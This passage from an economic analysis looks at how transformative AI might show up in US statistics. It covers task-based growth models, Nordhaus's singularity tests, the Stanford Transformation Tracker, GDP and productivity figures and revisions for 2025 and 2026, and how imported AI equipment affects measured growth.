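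The elasticity also determines how income is divided. When the improved half's output rises tenfold, its share of income falls from 50% to 9% at an elasticity of 0.5, but rises to 76% at an elasticity of 2. An AI industry that keeps improving while its share of income shrinks is therefore a sign of weak links.

### Why some estimates are so low

The economist Daron Acemoglu also works from tasks, multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on by the average cost saving on those tasks. Suppose AI could do 20% of tasks, companies found it worthwhile for a quarter of those within ten years, and it cut the cost of the tasks it took on by 15%. Productivity would rise by 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75% over the decade. These inputs are illustrative, but Ruan reports that Acemoglu's own calibration also gives a modest near-term gain.

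The weak-link model with movable workers gives almost the same answer for those inputs, so it can show how the low estimates turn into high ones. Every row below uses an elasticity of 0.5 and a ten-year period.

| Share of tasks | Cost saving on those tasks | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% | 3.2% |
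| 50% | 100% | 300% | 15% |
| 73% | 100% | About 1,270% | 30% |

Theorists argue most about the elasticity, but raising it to 2 only increases the gain in the top row from 0.8% to 0.9%. Almost all of the difference there between Acemoglu and the explosive-growth models comes from how many tasks AI covers and how much it saves on each. But in the last two rows, the gain has no limit when the elasticity is 2.

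The calculation omits any speed-up in research and the extra machines that people would build with the higher income. Both omissions lower the estimate, by a little in the top rows and by a lot in the bottom ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) varies AI's capabilities explicitly, and in the most modest of its three scenarios AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

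Task coverage is the input most likely to go out of date. Trammell and Korinek cite a finding from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks AI can handle has doubled about every seven months. But AI's ability to complete longer tasks on a test does not translate directly into a larger share of the economy's work.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist Nordhaus proposed six tests to distinguish an approaching "singularity" from ordinary growth. He defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year. The tests are the same in his 2017 working paper and the version he published in 2021.

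His model combines labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, whose productivity rises quickly. In one simulation, labour is constant, the productivity of capital rises by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth increases only gradually for decades, then becomes extremely high after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, so rapid growth in pay would not be evidence against a singularity.

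| Test | Why it should move | What Nordhaus found in US data to about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above one | Otherwise scarce labour holds output back | Close to one, and too uncertain to call |
| Productivity growth is rising | Output grows faster than labour | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital share is rising | Machines do more of the work, so their owners receive more of the income | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
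| Capital-to-output ratio is rising ever faster | Quality-adjusted information capital grows faster than output | No: it has fallen slowly since 1960, and lately has been almost flat |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Firms shift towards the input that improves fastest | Yes, mainly through intellectual property; the share of computing equipment has fallen recently |
| Productivity growth is rising outside information technology | Official statistics may miss better technology, but its users should still become more productive | No broad acceleration |

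Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive tests in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when the capital share passes 80%. The share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, if its recent trend continued, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which kept three of the six tests, rated the capital share as strong evidence of transformation but productivity growth as neutral.

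The straight-line projection is the weakest step, because the capital share does not rise linearly in the model. The ratio of capital income to labour income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity of substitution and effective capital includes improvements in quality. At Nordhaus's elasticity of 1.25, the multiplier is 0.2, so if the stock of machines grows by 5% a year and their productivity by 10%, the ratio rises by 3% a year. Starting from 40%, the capital share rises by about 0.7 points in the first year. A higher share then speeds up growth, which builds capital faster, so the share reaches 80% in roughly 50 years, compared with about 85 on the straight-line projection.

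A rise in the capital share of 0.7 points a year is close to the 0.5 that Nordhaus observed. The early decades of a singularity would therefore look much like the rise already under way, which Nordhaus suspects is due in large part to housing and measurement problems. The likelihood ratio for a slowly rising capital share must then be close to one. A jump of two or three points in a single year would be much better evidence.

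### Which way should the capital-to-output ratio go?

Nordhaus expects this ratio to rise, while the Stanford researchers dropped the test because they could not predict whether it would rise or fall. Much of the disagreement is about timing.

Companies have to build data centres and robots before they can earn much from them, so the ratio of capital to output may rise at first. Once machines can reproduce themselves, the ratio is 1/q in the growth formula, and it has to fall for growth to speed up. The US ratio is about 2.4, based on a capital stock of about $70 trillion and annual output of about $29 trillion. In the earlier example, 30% growth needed $1.75 of output a year from each dollar of machines, a ratio of less than 0.6.

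Some of the disagreement also comes from how capital is measured. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality, so a chip that computes twice as fast counts as twice as much capital. On that measure, the ratio of capital to output rises in his model and then levels off. If capital is instead measured by what it cost to build, his equation for the final stage implies that output per unit of capital grows as fast as machines improve, so the ratio falls.

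A rise could therefore mean that a transformation is starting, or only that firms have built more data centres than they need. A fall could mean that machines have become very productive, or that firms have stopped investing.

### The usual order, and what would reverse it

In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed the symptoms of an economic take-off in order. First, money, chips, talent and energy would flow into AI while its capabilities advanced quickly. Scientific progress would then speed up in other fields, and cognitive work would lose value relative to other things. Robots that can build more robots would also lower the relative value of physical work, and rapid economic growth would come last.

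The statistics would change in roughly this order, starting with AI investment, followed by the capital share, productivity, and output. Investment leads because companies have to pay for machines before using them. The capital share can move before productivity because replacing a worker with a slightly cheaper machine shifts income from wages to capital. If a firm replaces an employee paid $50,000 a year with a system that costs $49,000 a year, it saves only $1,000, but $49,000 that used to be wages now goes to the suppliers and owners of machines. Productivity rises substantially only when the machines become much cheaper or better. Output can lag behind output per hour if displaced workers stay out of work for a while.

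Labour productivity is a safer series to watch than total factor productivity (TFP). If growth comes entirely from machines making more machines of the same kind, capital accounts for all of it, so TFP growth can stay at zero while output explodes.

The order in which indicators change depends on several assumptions. In Trammell and Korinek's task model, automation at first helps workers by concentrating them on the tasks that machines cannot do, so productivity and wages can rise well before the capital share does. In one calibration they discuss, wages rise and later fall to a low level as automation becomes complete, so a forecaster would be wrong to find healthy wage growth reassuring during the first phase.

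The capital share might also never move much, even if output grows very quickly. This could happen if machines can make other machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people and labour keeps a constant share of the income from making them. Trammell and Korinek regard this as an edge case, but it is a reason to look separately at the industries that make robots and computers. In data up to 2025, they found little sign that this process had begun there.

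The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour may be a late signal. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data that improve their machines at each task, and this leads to runaway growth even though capital and labour are complements at any given moment. An economist estimating the elasticity from past data could find it below one for years and wrongly conclude that runaway growth is unlikely.

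A model that Trammell and Korinek adapt from earlier work implies even less warning. In it, robots that can do any job already exist but cost more than human workers. Ordinary growth raises wages until robots become cheaper. Growth then accelerates and the labour share falls towards zero, but neither leaves its normal path before that point. Observers could see the change coming only by comparing the price of robots with wages.

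Official data would be least useful as a warning if AI started by automating research. Trammell and Korinek point out that in this case the theory predicts "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators". AI systems could improve one another for some time inside a few companies without much effect on national output. In Nordhaus's model, by contrast, labour declines over decades, and he was confident that this decline "will flash warning signals". A more useful series for detecting automated research would be the split of AI companies' research budgets between computers and people. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study which found that capital's share of AI research was already growing at an accelerating rate.

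## US output, productivity and labour-share figures in 2025 and 2026

Transformative AI is usually expected to show up first in AI investment, then in the capital share, then in productivity and last in output. US figures for late 2026 are consistent with an early stage of this sequence. Investment is booming and workers receive the smallest share of business income on record, while productivity growth is respectable and output growth over the past year is ordinary. But the same figures could easily appear without transformative AI, because the labour share was falling long before companies used AI, and investment booms are common.

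### Output

In October 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated that US GDP grew at an annualised rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November, raised the estimate to 4.3%. A warning threshold of 4% would therefore have been crossed only after the revision.

The growth is probably real, because BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes instead of spending, and that method gives 4.4%. But growth over the full four quarters was much less remarkable, at about 2.3%. *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* (McBride, 2026) gives 2.5% for the first quarter and 2.2% for the second, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives 0.2% for the last quarter of 2025.

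Growth in a single quarter has been misleading before. On the latest figures, growth jumped from 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second. For the third quarter, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) gave 4.4%. BEA must have lowered that figure since, because Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) describes the latest figure, 4.3%, as the fastest pace since the third quarter of 2023. On the figures available at the time, an alarm set at 4% growth would have gone off for the third quarter of 2025. Output hardly grew in the next quarter, which included a government shutdown.

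AI contributed to growth in 2026 mainly as something companies buy. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at a 12.7% rate and spending on information processing equipment at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Building a data centre adds to GDP in the quarter when the builders do the work, whether or not the AI inside it ever makes anyone more productive. Software led the upward revision to investment in November, mostly because statisticians had revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

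Consumer spending also grew fast, at 4.2%, and inflation rose to 3.8% in the year to October. Christopher Rupkey, an economist quoted in Khaleej Times, blames "old-fashioned economic demand pressures". That fits an economy where people are spending more than it can easily produce. If AI were already adding a lot to what the economy can produce, inflation should be easier to contain.

### Productivity and the labour share

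The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes productivity figures for the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government and non-profit organisations. According to The Tribune (2026), output in this sector grew at a 3.7% rate in the third quarter and hours worked at a 0.1% rate, so labour productivity rose at a 3.6% rate.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Annualised rate for the quarter | Change over four quarters |
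|---|---|---|
| GDP | 4.3% | About 2.3% |
| Labour productivity, nonfarm business | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Hourly pay after inflation, nonfarm business | 1.1% | 1.0% |

BLS calculated the productivity figure before BEA revised GDP. Nonfarm business produces roughly three quarters of GDP, so if the whole revision falls in that sector, its output grew about 1.2 percentage points faster than BLS first estimated, and quarterly productivity growth would be near 4.8%. Four-quarter growth would rise only from 2.1% (BLS, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*) to about 2.4%. *WOCHENVORSCHAU/7. bis 13. Dezember (50. KW)* (2026), a German calendar of financial events, lists the release of the revised productivity figures for 8 December.

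Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Over nearly seven years, the extra 0.7 points have made an hour of work almost 5% more productive than it would have been on the old trend. The timing makes it harder to attribute this gain to AI. About three of those years came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and productivity growth over the latest four quarters, when companies used far more AI than before, was no faster than the average since 2019.

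It is also far below the pace that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call transformative, which is at least three to five times the historical average. Their threshold is for TFP growth, but the same multiples of 1.5% would be 4.5% to 7.5% for labour productivity. A revised quarterly figure of 4.8% would fall inside that range, but only for one quarter. In the same quarter, productivity grew only 0.3% in manufacturing, where machines would eventually have to start making more machines.

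The labour share fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It has been falling for decades, so new lows are fairly common and are not alarming in themselves. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Xupeng Chen of New York University puts the fall since the 1960 peak at about 19% and attributes it to globalisation, earlier automation and, more recently, the growth of very large and profitable firms.

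The speed of the labour share's fall matters more than its record low. Over the past four quarters, productivity grew by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%. If the prices that businesses charge rose as fast as the prices that consumers pay, the labour share fell by the difference of 1.1%, or about 0.6 percentage points. Nordhaus observed that the capital share rose by about 0.5 points a year after 2000, long before current AI, so the latest fall looks like a continuation of that trend.

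However, Chen's model starts from a labour share of 56% for 2024. A fall from there to 53.0% would be about three points in two years, which would be much harder to dismiss. But the 56% is a rounded model input, and BLS often revises the series. Using the labour share as a warning would require comparing 2024 and 2026 figures from the same release.

### How the Transformation Tracker works

The Transformation Tracker (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) tries to distinguish a signal from ordinary movement. The lab first published the tracker's twelve series in June as the "Takeoff Tracker" and later renamed it. The tracker starts with three of Nordhaus's six tests. It omits the elasticity of substitution because nobody produces timely and consistent estimates of it, and unmeasured productivity gains because official accounts, by definition, have no data on them. It adds interest rates, energy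 use and a few of the lab's own series.

The newest readings are from 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Reading | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively unusual |
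| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
| Computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
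| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The researchers reach each reading in five steps.

1. They put the series in a form where a rise points towards transformation. For shares, they use the logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), because a share can't go above 100% but its logit can grow without limit. A share of 40% has a logit of −0.41 and a share of 80% has a logit of 1.39. The logit of the capital share is also the logarithm of the ratio of capital income to labour income, whose growth rate Nordhaus's model describes.

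2. They fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. Real series stay above or below their trend for a while, so the researchers let each year's deviation depend on earlier ones. This is the "AR(p)" part of the method, where p is the number of earlier periods that matter.

3. They use the fitted line and its deviations to generate many artificial histories, and then fit a new line to each of these. The new lines differ a little, which shows how uncertain the original line was.

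4. For each artificial history, they simulate the years after 2019 as though the trend had stopped rising or falling in 2010. The simulated values therefore scatter around the level that the line had reached in 2010.

5. They compare the latest one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulations. At or above the 95th percentile, the reading is "strong evidence", and between the 80th and the 95th it is "mild". At or below the 20th it is "contradictory", and anything else is "neutral".

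The one-year average is sensible because quarterly GDP is volatile. The third-quarter figures came after the July readings, but growth of 2.3% over a year is unlikely to change the output reading.

### Machines that make machines

A product's network-adjusted capital share is the fraction of each dollar spent on it that ends up with owners of capital, either at the firm that made it or anywhere along the chain of suppliers. Some of the dollar goes to wages and profits at the firm that made the product, and the rest goes to that firm's suppliers, who also pay wages, earn profits and buy from their own suppliers.

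Suppose a manufacturer sells a computer for $100. It pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital, and spends $40 on parts. The parts maker pays $10 in wages, keeps $20 and spends $10 on metal, and the metal company pays $5 in wages and keeps $5. Owners of capital across the three companies receive 30 + 20 + 5 = $55, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55%. The manufacturer's own capital share is 50%, because the $60 it doesn't spend on parts is split equally between wages and capital.

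For a whole economy, let k be a row of numbers giving the capital income per dollar of sales in each industry, and let A be a table of what each industry spends on every other industry's products per dollar of sales. The network-adjusted shares are

k + kA + kA² + … = k(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each term goes one step further back along the supply chain, like the 30, 20 and 5 cents in the example.

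If the share for electronics reached 100%, nobody in the supply chain would earn wages for making electronics. Machines would make the chips and computers that go into more machines, and human labour would no longer limit production. Under this condition, the growth models in the previous section allow output to grow in proportion to the stock of machines. But ordinary supply-chain tables leave out the factories and tools that a firm keeps for years, so the industries that build those would also have to get close to 100%.

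The measure could detect machines reproducing themselves while people still make most consumer goods, which the overall capital share could miss. It should also give fewer false alarms, because rising house rents or a change in tax rules can raise the national capital share but have little effect on the share in electronics. The main exception is market power. If a parts supplier with few competitors doubles its prices, more of each dollar goes to its shareholders even though machines haven't replaced any workers.

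In July, labour's share of spending on electronics was flat or falling slightly. This is the most useful neutral reading in the table, because the US seems unlikely to be close to machine-driven growth while that share holds steady. It is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, a process that could advance a long way before any factory changed.

### Six readings out of twelve

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) counted two strong readings, three mild and seven neutral in May. By July one neutral series had become mild. The researchers conclude there is no decisive evidence of transformation, though six positive readings out of twelve sounds like a lot. The cut-offs imply how many of each reading to expect if nothing had changed.

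| Reading | Chance for one series | Expected among twelve | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 20% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Neutral | 60% | 7.2 | 6 |
| Mild | 15% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Strong | 5% | 0.6 | 2 |

The twelve series aren't independent. Output growth and labour productivity growth mostly rise and fall together, electricity is a large part of energy use, and three of the series describe what kinds of assets businesses own. If the series were independent, six or more positive readings would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If they were really six pairs, with the two series in each pair always moving together, three or more positive pairs would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

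The flat trend matters more. For example, a made-up share might rise by half a point a year, from 35% in 1997 to 46% in 2019, and usually stay within a point of its trend. The trend line passes 41.5% in 2010, so the simulated values scatter around that level, and the cut-off for strong evidence is about 43%. The share would already have been above the cut-off in 2014. In 2026 it would count as strong evidence whether it had kept rising at the same rate, stopped rising in 2019, or fallen by two points since 2019.

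Both series with strong readings in July are of this kind, and the researchers note that each continues its historical upward trend. For such series, a strong reading was almost certain whether or not AI was about to transform the economy, so the likelihood ratio is about one. Four of the other ten series are positive, which would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if the series were independent.

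The researchers hold the trend flat because extending the old trend would treat a slow, persistent rise as normal. Publishing a second reading for each series, with the trend extended, would show whether any of them had sped up since 2019. The capital share would probably be neutral on that test.

Holding the trend flat has the opposite effect on a series that was falling. US productivity growth was slower in the 2010s than in the late 1990s, so its trend line slopes down and is higher in 2010 than just before the pandemic. Productivity growth therefore has to regain its 2010 level before the researchers count any of the rise as evidence. The same is true of real interest rates, which fell for most of the two decades before 2019. A mild reading for interest rates is therefore more informative than a strong one for the capital share.

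Computing equipment's share of business equipment has only returned to its level in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom. No transformation followed then, which weakens the current reading as a warning sign.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

When Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its twelve indicators, its director, Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators". Most of the twelve are lagging indicators. The lab's other main project tracks employment in occupations that AI could affect. It might give earlier notice, particularly through changes in the employment of early-career workers, because companies can stop hiring juniors without firing anyone and entry-level office work is often work that AI does well.

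The lab finds that employment trends across occupations are correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to help people do their tasks better. If AI had nothing to do with the changes in employment, there would be no obvious reason for that difference.

Economists still disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Programming is one of the jobs in which people most often use AI to automate work, so a slump in technology hiring could produce the same correlation.

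Chen's results on pay show that older trends can easily look like an effect of AI. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, each extra unit of AI exposure was associated with 6.5 percentage points less wage growth between 2019 and 2023. But the same comparison for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, gives a gap of 3.9 points. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Chen found no significant relationship between exposure and employment growth. The groups are too broad to show much about junior staff, so these results don't refute the Stanford finding, but they are a good reason to check trends in exposed occupations before 2022.

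Even a severe problem for young workers would barely show up in national figures. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the lab's sample in November 2022. If a fifth of them worked in the most exposed jobs and their employment in those jobs fell by 15%, total employment would fall by about 0.2%. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, and graduates who couldn't find a first job in software would have had almost no effect on it. Chen makes a similar point about hiring freezes, which probably come before layoffs but are harder to spot because the jobs are never created.

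### Eleven predictions that could fail

Chen's eleven predictions concern a slump in demand rather than a growth take-off. Chen also states which results would refute them, several with a deadline of 2028, while the Tracker's readings come with no such results.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rises or pay stagnates in exposed white-collar jobs | Pay grows faster, or unemployment is lower, than in other jobs through 2028 |
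| Software companies that charge per user lose revenue | Existing customers keep spending over 110% of what they spent before, and per-user pricing survives |
| Employers ask for more qualifications for the same exposed jobs | They ask for fewer |
| Spending falls mostly among high earners | It falls evenly, or mostly among low earners |
| Loans to software firms owned by private equity go bad | Defaults stay below their historical rate, and private valuations stay close to public ones |
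| Money changes hands more slowly while GDP grows | Its speed is steady or rising |
| AI improves too fast for new kinds of work to keep up | Test scores level off, or fewer than 20% of companies deploy AI through 2028 |
| In sectors that AI affects, prices fall by less than pay | Prices fall by more than pay, so real incomes rise |
| New kinds of work absorb too few displaced workers | They absorb workers as fast as in past waves of automation |
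| Card-payment fees shrink as AI agents find cheaper ways to pay | Fees hold steady, and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency) stay below 5% of card volume |
| Borrowers with excellent credit in technology cities miss mortgage payments | They miss no more than the national average |

Chen expects the earliest signs to come from the predictions about white-collar jobs and software revenue. The prediction about AI's rate of improvement is meant to give warning before any economic effects appear.

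Stating in advance what would prove a prediction wrong is much better than watching a chart and deciding afterwards, but a prediction can pass its test and still be poor evidence of AI's effects. Pay in exposed occupations was already growing more slowly before generative AI, so the first prediction would probably come true by 2028 even if AI had no effect on wages. The sixth has a similar problem, because the rate at which money changes hands in the US fell from 2.19 times a year in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025, and that fall began long before AI could have caused it.

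Chen also defines "Ghost GDP" as output growth minus growth in workers' total pay. Because hours worked affect both, this is roughly productivity growth minus growth in hourly pay. The third-quarter figures put it at about 2.5 percentage points for the quarter and 1.1 over the year. The 1.1-point gap is also what lowered the labour share, so tracking both measures would count the same signal twice.

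The slump Chen describes had not started by late 2026. It would begin with high earners cutting their spending, but in the third quarter higher-income households drove most of the growth in consumer spending, which was the fastest since late 2024. The slump is not the likely outcome in Chen's model either. In 2,000 simulations with different assumptions, new work typically absorbed the displaced workers, and about 14% produced a severe shortfall in demand.

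## How measurement delays or distorts the signal

Most of the US figures for 2025 and 2026 are provisional, because statisticians revise their estimates for years. Some would mislead a forecaster even if they were exact, because national accounts count AI spending before AI has done anything useful and leave out some of what AI does later. A forecaster needs to know which of these problems cause false alarms, which hide a real change, and which only delay its detection.

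### Figures that change after publication

In August 2026, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter productivity growth at an annualised 1.4%. BLS left the figure unchanged in September and raised it to 2.1% in November, a revision The Tribune attributes to stronger output growth. A forecaster watching for a break from the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5% would have seen no sign of one in August and a modest pickup only in November, though the quarter had ended in June.

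Other recent quarters have moved in both directions.

| Quarter | First official estimate of productivity growth | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% (January 2026) | 5.2% (September 2026) |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (March 2026) | 1.6% (September 2026) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% (August 2026) | 2.1% (November 2026) |

When BLS published its 2.8% productivity growth figure in March, growth seemed to be twice its old rate. Six months later, growth for the same quarter looked ordinary. The January release was also two months late because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to The Productivity Institute, a British research body.

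The revisions are scheduled. BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends, extending recent trends to fill gaps in the data, and publishes two more over the following two months. Annual updates, now released in September, add better source data for at least the previous five years. Roughly every five years, a larger update can also change definitions. BLS calculates productivity from BEA's output figures, publishes it within 40 days of the quarter's end, and revises it about 30 and 90 days later. BEA's annual update now reaches the productivity figures in November, which probably explains the jump to 2.1%.

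*Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares BEA's early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones. The first estimate of real GDP growth differed from the latest by 1.21 percentage points on average. The third estimate differed by 1.19, so waiting two more months improves accuracy very little. Upward and downward revisions to GDP cancelled out over the whole period. But for business investment, where AI appears first, the average difference was 3.3 points, and the first estimates were on average one point too low.

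Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the first estimate of GDP growth is above 5%, and revisions follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 1.56 points that Fixler and colleagues report. The alarm would go off wrongly about 10% of the time when the latest estimate ends up at 3%, and fail to go off about 26% of the time when it ends up at 6%. If a later update raises the quarter's growth above 5%, the alarm is delayed rather than missed.

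Productivity is harder to estimate than GDP because BLS leaves out government and most non-profits, whose output BEA revises much less. In a study of its own revisions, BLS found that the third estimate of quarterly growth differed from the first by 0.76 points on average, so the revision to the second quarter of 2026 was normal in size. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) followed each quarter from 2000 to 2015 for five years, after which the figures hardly changed. By then they differed from the first estimate by 1.64 points on average.

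The same study found that first estimates vary less than final ones, probably because extending recent trends makes an unusual quarter look more normal. On average, the first estimate was about 1.1 points plus 0.57 times the final figure. For a quarter whose final growth was 7.5%, the top of the range that would count as transformative, the formula gives a first estimate of about 5.4%. Forecasters can't just scale up every high first estimate, because Glaser and colleagues found no significant link between the size of a first estimate and its later revision.

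Forecasters can avoid much of the revision error by using growth over four quarters. Annualising a quarter's growth multiplies any error by about four, and BLS found that revisions to four-quarter growth were only about a third as large as revisions to annualised quarterly growth. But a sudden rise in growth takes a year to show up fully in a four-quarter figure.

### How long it takes to recognise a new trend

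Even final figures vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Between 2000 and 2015, the final estimates of quarterly productivity growth had a standard deviation of 2.90 points around an average of 1.86%. If quarters are independent, the average of *n* quarters has a standard error of 2.90/√n. A forecaster who announces a new trend only when the average is at least two standard errors above the old trend would do so by chance about 2% of the time.

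If the true trend has risen by *d* points, the forecaster has an even chance of detecting the rise after (2 × 2.90/d)² quarters, and about an 84% chance after (3 × 2.90/d)² quarters, when the rise equals three standard errors. The table starts from the old trend of 1.5%.

| New trend | Rise | Quarters for an even chance | Quarters for an 84% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.7 points | 69 | 155 |
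| 3.0% | 1.5 points | 15 | 34 |
| 4.5% | 3 points | 4 | 9 |
| 7.5% | 6 points | 1 | 3 |

The first row shows the rise in the official figures since 2019. Over the 27 quarters it has lasted, the standard error is 0.56 points, so the rise is 1.25 standard errors and would occur by chance about one time in ten. The last two rows show the lower and upper ends of the transformative range. Growth that fast would be clear within about two years at most, whereas confirming the present pickup might take more than seventeen years.

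The calculation is rough. Recessions and recoveries last several quarters, which makes the wait longer. But if BEA overestimates output in one quarter, growth looks too fast in that quarter and too slow in the next, and the two errors mostly cancel in an average over several quarters.

Economists can also shorten the wait by using more than one series. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, assumed that productivity, consumption and workers' pay share a trend that switches between high and low growth, and found strong evidence of a switch in the mid-1990s. Economists at the Cleveland Fed (2025) report that a similar model could detect the trend changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. In early 2025 it gave a 41% chance that productivity was in a high-growth period.

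A year later, in the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Abdelrahman and Foerster ran a similar model on two measures of productivity and did not find strong evidence of a shift to high growth. They note that the signals were also mixed early in the 1990s productivity revival.

A two-year delay may be tolerable for a central bank setting interest rates, but if the growth rate doubled every year, it would rise from 5% to 30% in 2.6 years, and the delay would take up most of that time. Kahn and Rich's method might also work less well for AI than for the internet. It uses pay as evidence about productivity, so if AI raises productivity while pay lags behind, the pay data will lower the estimated trend and lengthen the delay.

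### The imported server

BEA calculates GDP by adding up what people, companies and governments spend on final goods and services, plus exports. Some of that spending is on things made abroad, so BEA subtracts imports to leave only domestic production. If a cloud company in Ohio buys a $100 server directly from a factory in Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports also rise by $100, and GDP doesn't change.

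| What happens | Investment | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company imports the server for $100 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| An American dealer imports it for $80 and sells it to the company for $100 | +100 | −80 | +20 |
| American builders put up $50 worth of data centre around it, using local materials | +50 | 0 | +50 |

The server affects GDP again when it starts running. If consumers pay for what it does, GDP rises. If another business pays, GDP rises only to the extent that that business produces more, because BEA deducts what companies buy from each other.

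GDP counts the dealer's $20 and the builders' $50 before anyone has used the server, so AI investment can raise growth before AI raises productivity, which is a false alarm for someone watching for transformative AI. Imports make the false alarm smaller, but they can also distort the timing of measured growth. If the server reaches port in March and the company installs it in April, a rise in inventories should offset the import in first-quarter GDP, but early data on inventories are patchy. When importers rushed to beat tariffs in the first quarter of 2025, output in the nonfarm business sector fell at a 0.9% rate, then grew at a 5.2% rate the next quarter. Some of that swing may have come from this timing problem.

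Estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ mainly because of imports. An October 2025 article in Mint reports Citigroup's estimate that annual spending on AI equipment had been rising by 0.9% of GDP a year since 2023. That figure includes imported equipment. Nathan Sheets of Citigroup said AI investment was adding to demand, but its productivity benefits had not yet raised growth.

Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimates that about $700 billion of investment contributed essentially nothing, presumably after subtracting imports.

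The third quarter of 2026 illustrates how much AI's contribution to GDP growth depends on the share of investment met by imports. Business investment is about a seventh of US GDP and grew at a 12.7% rate, so it contributed about 1.8 points to the first estimate of 3.4% GDP growth. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes almost all of the investment growth to AI. It also reports that real imports rose at a 19.7% rate, and that computer chips and related products explain most of the growth in the trade deficit. If imports met three quarters of the extra investment, AI's contribution would be under half a point.

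| Estimate | Period | Size | Treatment of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, in Mint | Each year since 2023 | Spending up by 0.9% of GDP | Includes them |
| Morningstar | 2025 | 0.4 points | Its summary doesn't specify |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | About zero | Apparently subtracts them |
| All growth in business investment | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | At most 1.8 points | Includes them |
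| The same, if imports met three quarters of it | Third quarter of 2026, annualised | About 0.45 points | Subtracts them |

A complete estimate would also subtract the investment that the AI boom has displaced. The National Memo reports that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and mentions builders who can't find workers. Some economists told Reuters that AI spending made the 3.4% third-quarter growth figure an unreliable picture of the US economy, according to Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*.

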